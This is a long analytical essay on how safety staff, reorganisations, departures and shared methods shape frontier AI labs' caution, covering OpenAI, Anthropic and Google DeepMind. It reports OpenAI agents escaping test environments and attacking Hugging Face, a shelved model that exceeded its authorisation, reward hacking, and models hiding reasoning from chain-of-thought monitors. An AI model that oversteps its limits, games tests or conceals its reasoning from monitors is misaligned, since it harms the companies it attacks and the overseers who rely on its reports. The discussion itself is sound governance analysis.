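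The July 2026 reorganisation was much broader. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, previously vice president of research and head of alignment. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, left, and Saachi Jain temporarily replaced him. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

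Chen wrote in a memo that coordinating safety work had become harder than ever because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them sooner, according to a Wired report quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). In a separate statement, which also appears in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, Chen said safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

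The following month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether new models could cause catastrophes. Work on biological and cyber risks moved to the teams that build the systems. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, described the change as part of a wider restructuring. In July, OpenAI still employed the head of preparedness it had hired earlier in the year.

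There is a reasonable case for splitting up a separate risk team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* points out that such a team can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on, because its members assess models that other people build. Staff who sit with the engineers learn about problems sooner and can propose a fix while it is still easy to make. Glaese, whom OpenAI put in charge of its safety teams, also came from alignment work.

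The danger is that a person responsible for both research and safety has to settle conflicts between the two privately, whereas a separate head of safety can take them to the chief executive or the board. Spreading safety staff among other teams also makes them a smaller minority on each team, which the naming experiment suggests is a weak position. Whether the new arrangement gives them more influence depends on whether they can delay a launch when the rest of the team objects, and Chen's public statement leaves that unclear.

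Repeated change also makes safety work harder. Besides Heidecke, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the departures of Achiam, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. It also cites a Wired report of a messy reorganisation among the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's strongest models. This happened just as people discovered that those models had broken out of their test environments and attacked other companies' systems. A safety researcher needs to know whom to call and to have that person's trust, and she has to start again each time the company moves her or replaces her manager.

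### Three dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), they had played an important part in investigating how OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that examined the attack.

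The two sides give different reasons for the firings. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking the company's intellectual property. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company also denied ever having fired anyone for raising concerns and said it still intended to bring in outside assessors.

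Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has kept the details of its investigation private. But both accounts concern how the researchers handled information, and the researchers say the trouble was their contact with outside organisations. Such contact can give staff influence, because an employee who cannot persuade her managers may have more success if an independent investigator publishes the same conclusion. The company decides whether she may talk to the investigator, and within what limits. If colleagues don't know why OpenAI dismissed the three, they may become more cautious even about permitted conversations. That would weaken outside scrutiny even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals.

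The three sent their letter to several bodies, including OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI said that this board committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee's few members formally have a power that dozens of researchers lack, but they depend on those researchers to know when to use it.

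### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, shortly before the dismissals, OpenAI dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. In OpenAI's own tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

This is a clear case of a frontier lab holding back a valuable product because of an alignment failure. It came after a summer in which OpenAI had lost several safety leaders and rearranged its teams, which is not the timing one would expect if more safety staff simply made a company more careful. Staff were still essential to design the tests, run them and report an unwelcome result, but OpenAI had for years employed people who could do this.

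Formal authority may explain more. Chen promised in July that safety work would have a more direct role in launch decisions, and two months later OpenAI stopped a launch because of a safety result. If the reorganisation caused this, critics who saw the merger only as a demotion for safety were wrong. But one decision is weak evidence, and OpenAI might have made the same choice under the old structure.

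Outside pressure explains the delay at least as well. The attack on Hugging Face had shown what can happen when OpenAI's agents exceed their authority, and the tests found a related fault in the new model. A second attack would have hurt OpenAI far more than a delay, especially while it was preparing to go public. The company also had a commercial reason to wait, because few customers want to give their passwords and files to an agent that ignores its limits.

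These explanations can all be partly true, because a test changes a release only if staff find the problem and leaders then act on it. If adding staff raises the chance of finding a dangerous fault from 50 to 90 per cent, and leaders act on such findings 10 per cent of the time, the chance of stopping the release rises by 4 percentage points. If leaders act 90 per cent of the time, it rises by 36. The summer's events probably made OpenAI's leaders much more willing to act, which would make each person who can run a good test more valuable. That is a reason for researchers who ruled out OpenAI because of its behaviour in 2024 to reconsider it, though the leaders' willingness may fade as people forget the attack.

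### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic probably has the most alignment researchers, so it is the obvious place to look for the benefits of concentration. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a published safety framework that defines which capabilities count as dangerous and what safeguards they require. In the first version, from 2023, the company pledged to pause developing more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe.

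Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) and *The end of voluntary pauses* (Transformer, 2026) reported that it had dropped this pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Companies' strongest models have recently been so close that first place can change within weeks, so Anthropic would seldom have a large enough lead to pause.

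By Ray's standard, which asked for more than a brief pause, this was a step backwards. It shows that a large safety staff and a strong safety culture don't guarantee that a company will keep a promise when doing so would hurt it. But the safety staff didn't necessarily lose an argument. Some of them may have wanted the change, reasoning that a careful company that stops alone lets a careless one take the lead. Outsiders don't know which side the staff took, so they can't judge its influence from its size.

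Another argument against firm promises comes from Shah, who told Wiblin that companies should avoid binding themselves to particular actions because opinions about the best action change. A few years ago, people liked the idea of training models on more alignment research so that the models could help with it. Many would now rather remove this research from the training data, partly because a misaligned model could use it to learn how its developers plan to catch misalignment. This is a good reason not to promise a particular method, but a weaker objection to a pledge to pause, which leaves a company free to choose any adequate safeguards.

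Formal authority mattered here mainly because Anthropic wrote the rule and could rewrite it. While the pledge was in force, an employee who thought a model's safeguards were inadequate could cite it when arguing with her managers. Now she also has to show that the company is far enough ahead of competitors, which depends on facts about them that she may not know.

The main outside pressure here was competition, which pushed Anthropic towards less caution, whereas the attack on Hugging Face probably pushed OpenAI towards more. That counts against making one lab good enough and relying on it. More alignment researchers at Anthropic can improve its tests and safeguards, but they can't give it a large enough lead to meet the new condition unless their work also makes its models more capable. Someone who wants Anthropic to be able to stop might help more by working at a rival it fears falling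 behind, if she could make that rival willing to stop too.

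## How safety methods spread from one lab to another

The formula with sixty researchers assumed that each lab can use whatever the other discovers. If that is wrong, a lab without a good team of its own may get little from research done elsewhere.

### From a result at one lab to a habit at another

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and now advises Anthropic on preparing for the risks of advanced AI. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 podcast interview, he described a simple remedy for reward hacking, such as when a model asked to write an app just types in the answers that the tests expect. The remedy is to tell the model during training that such shortcuts are fine, then tell it in real use that they aren't. A model that takes a shortcut in training is then at least following instructions, so the reward doesn't teach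 it to disobey. Karnofsky said this apparently works to some extent.

Before the idea can improve another company's models, the lab that thought of it must publish it. Somebody at the second lab has to notice it among the other new papers and decide it is worth trying. She then has to reproduce the result on her own lab's models, which may have learned from different data and different rewards. She should also check that the shortcuts haven't just become harder to see, a danger Karnofsky himself raised. If the method works, she has to persuade the people who train the next model to use it, and remind them when they rebuild their training process a few months later. A method can be dropped at this last stage because the person who cared about it was busy.

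Research is exportable if its results are public and don't depend on one company's private systems, so that another lab can use them. The remedy for reward hacking is highly exportable, since anyone who trains models can try it after reading a one-paragraph description. A tool that monitors how Anthropic's employees use Claude is much less exportable because it has to fit Anthropic's software, though another lab could copy the design.

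Limited publication often slows the spread of safety methods between labs. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) wrote on Anthropic's behalf that companies do a significant part of the work on testing models for misalignment internally and publish it late or never. A researcher who joins a large lab hoping to help every lab should therefore ask what her employer will let her publish.

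### Absorptive capacity

A published method is of little use to a lab where nobody understands it. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) gave that name to a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about the subject. One of their examples was a study in which students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they already knew another language, Pascal.

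A firm's own research therefore both produces new knowledge and helps the firm use other people's. The second benefit grows as outside knowledge becomes harder to apply. If a finding took no special expertise to use, doing research in the same field wouldn't help a firm absorb it.

Cohen and Levinthal also discussed "gatekeepers", employees who follow outside work and translate it for their colleagues. Relying on a few of them may not be enough, because the colleagues need some background to understand what they hear. When a field changes fast and nobody knows where in the firm a finding will be useful, it's better for many employees to follow outside work. By this reasoning, even a lab with an excellent safety researcher is in a weak position if she is the only one keeping up with the field.

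The lab also cannot easily wait and hire a team when it needs one. To apply outside knowledge, people must know the firm's own routines and problems, which they learn only by working there. Waiting also risks what Cohen and Levinthal called "lockout". A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may miss the signs that the field has become important and so see no reason to start again, while catching up gets more expensive.

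Members of a large team who share a specialised language communicate well with each other but may stop taking in ideas from elsewhere. A lab that employs most of the field's alignment researchers could spread many methods to other labs while adopting few of theirs.

The sixty-researcher illustration can show how absorptive capacity affects the case for concentration. Suppose a lab with n alignment researchers can use a share n/(n + 5) of the other lab's findings, so a lab with five researchers can use half of them and a lab with no researchers can use none. The 5 in this formula is invented, like the illustration's other figures. Each lab's usable research is its own plus what it absorbs, and each lab has a weight of 0.5. The table uses r = 4, a value at which gathering everyone at one lab came out ahead in the original illustration.

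| Split | Usable research | Original value | Value with absorptive capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/0 | 0.50 | 4.43 | 2.43 |
| 50/10 | 0.78 | 4.35 | 3.79 |
| 30/30 | 0.81 | 4.23 | 3.98 |

The 60/0 split falls from first place to a distant last, because its research now benefits only one of the two labs. The ranking of the other splits depends on how many people it takes to absorb a finding. If a single researcher could use half of what the other lab publishes, 50/10 would beat 30/30 by 4.20 to 4.18.

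It is too pessimistic to assume that a lab with no alignment researchers gains nothing from easy methods. Its engineers know how to train models, so they could try the remedy for reward hacking right away, but they are less likely to know how it can fail or to look for failures. Cohen and Levinthal were writing about commercial innovation, and nobody has measured absorptive capacity for alignment research. AI agents like those in Chen and colleagues' study may soon make methods easy to reproduce, but someone would still have to decide what to reproduce and argue for keeping it.

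### Karnofsky's case for cheap measures

Karnofsky thinks a leading lab such as Anthropic can do a lot of good by finding measures that reduce risk and making them cheap and practical, so that competitors are more likely to adopt them. He compared this with solar power, which needed a lot of research before it could compete with coal on its own merits. He told 80,000 Hours that several alignment methods had already spread throughout the industry, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and constitutional AI, which trains it on written principles.

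He also hopes that other companies will adopt Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters against attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous help. Anthropic had to work hard to make the filters work at all, and then do more work to reduce the compute they need. He thinks a lab can manage this work if its reputation for safety attracts better staff than its rivals have.

Karnofsky pointed out that he is not neutral, since he works at Anthropic and is married to its president. He has seen cheap measures spread in another industry. Open Philanthropy funded campaigners who asked grocers and fast-food companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. Once a few had agreed, the rest followed quickly, and he told Wiblin that companies had kept perhaps half of the pledges or more. He thought this worked only because the change was cheap for the companies and still helped the animals.

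The egg campaign is a less encouraging precedent than it appears. The companies changed suppliers because protesters threatened them with bad publicity, not because they had been offered a better product, and many may still have broken their promises. A lab could similarly announce a safety method and then use it on only one product, or only until the next deadline.

The alignment methods that spread are also a biased sample. RLHF makes chatbots more useful, so companies had a reason to copy it whether or not they cared about safety. Karnofsky acknowledged that some people consider it and its successors commercial innovations for this reason. Their spread is weak evidence that labs will copy a measure customers never notice, such as searching a model for hidden goals.

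A measure that is easy for Anthropic to adopt may be hard for another lab. Shah's account of Gemini suggests that much of the work is checking what else a change breaks, which Anthropic can't do for Google. Karnofsky believes that many people in the race don't acknowledge the risks or don't mind them, so the labs that most need a method may be the least interested in it. He doesn't think exporting safety methods is enough, and believes the risk can't become really low without government rules that bind everyone.

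In a forum debate about how many AI projects the world should have, one participant argued that a single lab that developed AI safely at a competitive price would leave the others without an excuse. Another replied that several companies had recently released models that lied blatantly, and that many customers, including the participant, used them anyway because they were more capable. Proof that a method works doesn't create demand for it at a second lab, and often someone inside that lab has to. Karnofsky's argument therefore better supports having one strong lab that exports its methods and a competent team at each rival than putting everybody at the exporting lab.

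### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Karnofsky gives an example of the kind of rule such policies contain: if a company's AI can help an ordinary person make a biological weapon, the company will try to make sure users can't easily get past the model's restrictions.

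Karnofsky's account suggests that the three labs' policies had a common source, although the dates make it look as though two labs copied the third. In 2023 he, Paul Christiano (an alignment researcher who helped invent RLHF) and METR noticed that AI companies wanted to be seen as responsible. They designed a kind of voluntary commitment that companies might accept, then piloted and promoted it. Governments also put pressure on the companies. Britain asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and Google DeepMind released its framework a few days before the next summit, in Seoul. Rivalry with Anthropic may have contributed, but the documented influence came from outside the labs.

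To write a framework, each lab needed safety staff who could identify dangerous capabilities and test for them. The framework can then give those people more influence. Nick Joseph, who works on training models at Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that the company's framework put safety teams under the same pressure as product teams, because a missing safeguard could hold up a launch. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's security team said it needed more staff to meet the new framework's requirements, and got them. These accounts are evidence of an effect at one lab, but both come from its employees.

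The basic design spread more easily than any firm promise to stop. METR's original materials included a clause letting a company continue if its competitors were going ahead with equally capable and equally unprotected models, as long as it said so openly. In April 2025 OpenAI added a similar provision to its framework, and Anthropic later dropped its pledge to pause. Companies keep many of their test results and internal arguments private, so outsiders can compare the published policies but can't easily tell whether similar policies lead to similar decisions.

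Frameworks may matter most as drafts for legislation. Karnofsky said that most of the AI regulation that had passed or looked likely to pass drew heavily on them. A law can bind a company that has no interest in safety and so wouldn't follow another lab's example. The company would still need competent staff to do more than complete the required paperwork.

### Training a model on written principles

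Constitutional AI is one of Karnofsky's examples of a method that spread, and most of its history is public. Anthropic described it in December 2022. In the first stage, a model writes an answer, criticises it against a written principle and revises it, and the developers train the model on the revised answers. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better. Those choices replace many of the human ratings used in RLHF.

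| Date | What happened | Relation to earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Google DeepMind presents Sparrow, a chatbot trained with written rules and human judges | Comes before Anthropic's paper |
| December 2022 | Anthropic presents constitutional AI, in which a model does much of the judging | Builds on RLHF, which OpenAI and DeepMind researchers developed together |
| May 2023 | Anthropic publishes the principles it uses for Claude | Lists Sparrow's rules among its sources |
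| September 2023 | Google researchers test AI feedback as a substitute for human ratings | Credit Anthropic's paper |
| December 2024 | OpenAI describes deliberative alignment, which teaches a model its safety rules and trains it to reason about them | Compares the method with constitutional AI |

Anthropic credits Google DeepMind as the source of some of its principles, and Google researchers credit Anthropic with the idea of AI feedback. Sparrow and constitutional AI look more like parallel invention than borrowing. They came out three months apart, which left little time for one team to copy the other, and giving a chatbot rules is an obvious thing to try.

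OpenAI's case is harder to classify. Its researchers clearly knew of constitutional AI, but their method may not have depended on it, since it relies on models that reason at length before answering. Some ideas may also have arrived with new employees such as Mia Glaese, the first author of the Sparrow paper, who now runs OpenAI's safety teams.

This record supports Karnofsky's claim that methods spread, but not the idea that one careful lab supplies the others. Each of these companies had people working on the problem, as Cohen and Levinthal would expect of firms that use each other's results. The method in this case also had obvious commercial value, and the companies chose to publish it. A lab that found a cheaper way to produce good training data might well keep it secret, even if it also made models safer.

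### A joint paper on monitoring models' reasoning

Researchers can also work with people at other labs while keeping their jobs. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, brought together 41 authors, including 11 from Google DeepMind, six from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and one each from Meta and Amazon. Neither lead author worked at a frontier lab. Korbak was at the UK's AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception. (OpenAI later hired both, and they are two of the three researchers it dismissed in 2026.)

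Their subject was the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. An automated monitor can read this text and flag signs of bad intent. Models caught cheating have written phrases as plain as "Let's hack". On hard tasks, a model of the usual design has to use the text as working memory, so it can't easily hide all of a complicated plan. But a lab could accidentally lose the ability to monitor reasoning this way. If developers reward reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to hide what it is doing. Some new designs also let a model reason without words.

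Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers measure how well a monitor can follow their models' reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when training or releasing a model. If monitoring became less reliable during training, a lab might go back to an earlier checkpoint. Every lab that follows this advice needs its own safety staff, because someone has to be there when an engineer proposes a faster design that also makes the reasoning unreadable.

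The authors spoke for themselves, not their employers, so the paper committed no company to anything. Outsiders can't tell whether a lab follows the advice unless the lab discloses how it trains its models. Three months later, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) made measurement easier by providing a ready-made prompt that lets any capable language model assess whether the reasoning is readable and covers what it should. A lab could use the prompt with very few safety staff, though deciding what to do about a falling score would take more expertise.

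### Testing each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their alignment tests on each other's public models. Both companies switched off some of the filters that would have interfered with the tests, and they exchanged results before publishing them in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often complied with simulated users' harmful requests. OpenAI (2025) reported that Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but refused to answer up to 70 per cent of questions designed to provoke false claims.

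The exchange needed safety staff at both companies, since each had to bring its own tests and understand the other's findings. A lab without such staff could have let others test its models but would have had little to offer in return. OpenAI said Anthropic's results largely matched its existing priorities, so they may not have changed its plans much, though a company would be unlikely to announce that a competitor had found something it had missed. OpenAI gained more from tests in areas it had not emphasised, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders. Bowman and colleagues said the exercise had taught Anthropic about its own models' limitations and helped it improve its tests, some of which it was preparing for other developers to use.

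Secrecy limited the exercise. Anthropic could not use any test that relied on a model's private reasoning text, so it couldn't look for bad intent where Korbak and colleagues, in the joint paper, thought it would be easiest to see. The tests also covered only released models, although a warning would be most useful before release.

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude over alleged misuse at around the same time as the joint safety tests, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic team up for joint AI safety study* (Gülen, 2025). TechBriefly reported that Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to improve competing products. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, said the dispute had nothing to do with the tests. Even so, an exchange that depends on goodwill between competitors could easily end when safety staff most need it.

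### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". In it, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories asked only for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause, and that they disagree among themselves.

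More than 1,200 people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed the letter (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). That is over three times the number of safety staff that Glass.ai found at four labs that spring. Even if Glass.ai missed many people, a large share of the signatories must have had other jobs. A letter like this can therefore spread from one lab to another without safety staff at both, though their arguments may have persuaded colleagues to sign. thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

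A year before the letter, Karnofsky rejected the idea that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would slow down if the others did. He thought that too many of them wanted to race, and that almost nothing would change if everyone said what they really thought. The signatures suggest that he underestimated how many people at the leading labs would publicly support coordination. Events had also changed minds. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Altman said developers might have to pace AI progress. But Karnofsky's argument was about the people who wouldn't sign such a letter.

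The letter spread a request rather than a method. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) counted 267 anonymous signatories out of 1,134, nearly a quarter, in a copy of the list from the first day. Secrecy is also a large part of the problem the letter describes, because a lab that can't see what its competitors are training can't check whether they have slowed down too.

### Embedded evaluators

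On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that labs let outside evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Altman promised OpenAI would match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). This is the sort of race to be responsible that Karnofsky hoped for, and it happened fast. But so far these are only pledges, and the egg companies' record is a reason to wait and see what the labs do.

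If the labs keep their commitments, evaluators who work with several of them could spread methods without anyone changing employer. METR, for example, could run the same test at two labs and tell both what a good result looks like. It couldn't tell one lab how the other had fixed a fault unless the other lab agreed. Limits on what evaluators may publish, like those in OpenAI's pilot, protect trade secrets, but they can also stop a useful safety fix from reaching other labs.

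Outside evaluators can replace some of a lab's safety staff in finding problems, but they are less able to fix them. They need someone at the lab to explain its systems, and they can't retrain a model themselves. A lab with a small alignment team could gain a lot from their visits, because they would bring tests the team had no time to build, and the team could act on the results. At a lab with no alignment team, the evaluators' report might go to managers who don't know what to do with it.

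## What researcher moves between labs show

Safety methods can spread between labs through publications, joint testing, and researchers who change jobs. A researcher who moves also brings skills and unfinished ideas that no paper describes. Such moves might also show whether a lab becomes less careful when safety staff leave, or more careful when they arrive.

### Who has changed labs

The table lists well-documented moves between frontier labs by people who worked on alignment or in broader safety roles. It leaves out the many engineers and executives who changed labs but did not do such work.

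| Date | Person | From | To | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI | DeepMind | Using debates between AI systems to help people judge them |
| 2020–21 | Dario and Daniela Amodei, Chris Olah, Jack Clark and others | OpenAI | Anthropic, which they founded | Safety research, interpretability and policy |
| January 2021 | Jan Leike | DeepMind | OpenAI | Led alignment research |
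| May 2024 | Jan Leike | OpenAI | Anthropic | Co-led Superalignment, then led a similar team |
| August 2024 | John Schulman | OpenAI | Anthropic | Led alignment work after Leike left |
| By December 2024 | Mia Glaese | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Training chatbots to follow written rules |
| March 2025 | Nicholas Carlini | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Finding ways to attack AI models |
| January 2026 | Andrea Vallone | OpenAI | Anthropic | How models should respond to distressed users |
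| February 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | Anthropic | OpenAI | Head of preparedness |

Since the start of 2024, four of these people have joined Anthropic and only Scandinaro has left it for a rival. None of these moves involved Meta or xAI. Meta's director of alignment, Summer Yue, came in 2025 from Scale AI, which supplies training data and isn't a frontier lab. No safety researcher's move to or from xAI seems to be as well documented.

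The earlier curve for local use, n/(n + 10), gives a rough estimate of the effect of one researcher moving from OpenAI to Anthropic. By McAleese's 2025 counts, OpenAI would go from 15 alignment researchers to 14 and lose 0.017 of its maximum local use. Anthropic would go from 40 to 41 and gain 0.004. If both labs matter equally, the loss is about four times the gain. But this estimate applies only if the researcher could still get something done at OpenAI, and some of those who left thought they no longer could.

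### The founding of Anthropic

Anthropic's founders held different jobs at OpenAI. According to Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026), Clark was its policy director and Jared Kaplan, a physicist, was a research consultant. More OpenAI staff soon followed them.

Explaining why he left OpenAI, Dario Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it's better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. He denied that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was the reason for the split, which people often describe as a quarrel about that deal or about safety. Safety was part of his vision, but he didn't mention a particular safety decision that led the group to leave.

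They continued their research at the new company. Olah had been studying the internal circuits of image models at OpenAI, and in December 2021 he and others at Anthropic published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which applied a similar approach to language models. Kaplan had worked with Amodei on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data and compute, and went on to develop constitutional AI at Anthropic.

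OpenAI's alignment research continued too. The company hired Leike from DeepMind in January 2021, perhaps partly to fill the gap, though that is a guess from the dates. Early in 2022 he co-wrote OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which used people's ratings to train a language model to follow instructions. Anthropic published its own work on training an assistant with human ratings a few weeks later.

The split therefore gave the field two productive groups instead of one. Nobody knows what the founders would have achieved at OpenAI, or whether OpenAI would have hired as many new researchers if they had stayed, so this isn't clear evidence that spreading people out worked. The new lab also soon began to attract alignment researchers from the older ones, so the split spread them over more labs in 2021 but contributed to their concentration later.

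### Leike and Schulman

When Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he said publicly that he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for some time and that safety had come second to new products. He made his complaint about compute, described earlier, in the same statement. He joined Anthropic within two weeks and said his team there would work on supervising models on tasks people can't easily check, using weak models to teach stronger ones, and automating alignment research.

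This was largely Superalignment's programme. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who helped write the team's December 2023 paper on weak models supervising stronger ones, also moved to Anthropic. He co-wrote the August 2026 study in which Claude agents corrected ten alignment failures. This is the clearest case since 2021 of a research programme moving with its people.

Anthropic might well have done similar work without them. Before Leike arrived, it was already studying how people can supervise more capable models, and any lab with good coding agents would probably have tried them on alignment research. Leike's arrival may have made the work happen earlier or on a larger scale, but that is an inference from the subject of the work.

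After OpenAI's Superalignment team ended, Schulman took over responsibility for alignment research, but he left three months later. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to investing in alignment. He and Leike had held similar jobs at OpenAI in the same year, yet their statements about the company almost contradict each other. Schulman may have been polite to former colleagues, or he may have had a better experience than Leike.

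Schulman stayed at Anthropic for about six months and contributed to *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. He then became chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up. PYMNTS reports that Lilian Weng, who ran safety systems at OpenAI until 2024, co-founded the company. OpenAI lost both Leike and Schulman in 2024, and Anthropic kept only Leike.

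Vallone may have moved to Anthropic more for the job than to follow Leike, a former colleague to whom she now reports, because she arrived about twenty months after he did. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*, she had spent three years at OpenAI, where she founded the "Model Policy" research team and worked on GPT-4 and GPT-5. In her last year there, she led research on how models should respond to users who become emotionally dependent on them or show signs of a mental health crisis.

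### Moves involving Google DeepMind

By December 2024 Glaese, the first author of Google DeepMind's Sparrow paper, had helped write OpenAI's paper on deliberative alignment, a related method. Vallone, who also helped write it, has since brought experience from that project to Anthropic.

Nat McAleese (not the Stephen McAleese who counted researchers) and Maja Trębacz, listed second and third on the Sparrow paper, also went to OpenAI. In June 2024 they and Leike published *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, in which a model helps human judges find mistakes in code. This was related to their earlier work because Sparrow had relied on human judges to notice broken rules. Google DeepMind lost all three of Sparrow's leading authors and still had about 30 alignment researchers in 2025. A team of that size can apparently survive such losses, though the count doesn't show whether Sparrow's line of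 research slowed down.

Carlini wrote in March 2025 that he was leaving because Google DeepMind's leaders didn't sufficiently support the high-impact security and privacy research he wanted to do and publish. A month later, the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced stricter reviews of papers and a six-month embargo on some of them. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a data-company founder who noticed that more people left as these rules tightened.

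If stricter publication rules drive out the researchers who most want to publish, less safety work will leave the lab, both because the rules hold back results and because the researchers who remain care less about releasing them. Those who leave will gather wherever the rules are looser, which could contribute to concentration even if nobody prefers working in a larger team.

### From Anthropic to OpenAI

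Scandinaro is the only person in the table who left Anthropic, the lab with the most alignment researchers, for a competitor. Tang (2026), in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*, writes that Scandinaro had been on an AI safety team at Anthropic. At OpenAI he became responsible for preparing for the risks of new models, a job the company had advertised in December 2025 with a base salary of up to $555,000.

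About six months later, OpenAI reportedly broke up the preparedness team. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety tests. One could cite the breakup as evidence that his move failed, or the shelving as evidence that it worked, but no public account connects him with either decision. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause in the same month he left, but there is no evidence that the two were related.

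His case does show that a lab with many safety staff can supply a leader for one with fewer. If Anthropic trains people who later run safety work elsewhere, concentrating some researchers there early in their careers could help other labs. But one example doesn't establish a pattern, and more moves have gone in the other direction.

### Why safety researchers leave

Most of the former lab employees Shlegeris spoke to had found the work unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. He wouldn't usually say they left in protest, since most hadn't criticised the labs directly.

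Readers of *Ten people on the inside* disagreed about how many safety researchers had left leading labs in protest. One thought only one or two had left over a lab's safety policies, while another counted about six who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. Part of the disagreement was over what counts as protest. A former employee said he had left partly because he found the company's leaders untrustworthy, but not because of its safety policies, which he considered a separate matter, so his departure could be classified either way.

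Public statements may also leave out the most important reasons for leaving. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and its documents allowed it to cancel the vested shares of those who refused. OpenAI dropped the practice after Vox revealed it. An employee who left before then without complaint may have been content or may have kept quiet to protect their shares.

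Many leavers don't join another frontier lab. Joshua Achiam left OpenAI in July 2026 after almost nine years. According to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va* (2026), he believed he could work on AI safety outside a frontier lab. Johannes Heidecke, who had succeeded Weng as head of safety systems, left the same month. He had joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021, according to Stan.

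Anthropic loses people in this way too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 and wrote of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* links this to the company's commercial growth and its work with the military, but Sharma was less specific and said he had seen the problem in himself and in society as well as at Anthropic. Jacob Coxon's reason for leaving Anthropic in September 2026 was clearer. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI nomina Paul Christiano nel comitato sicurezza modelli* reports that he thought companies were racing towards superintelligence without the means to control it.

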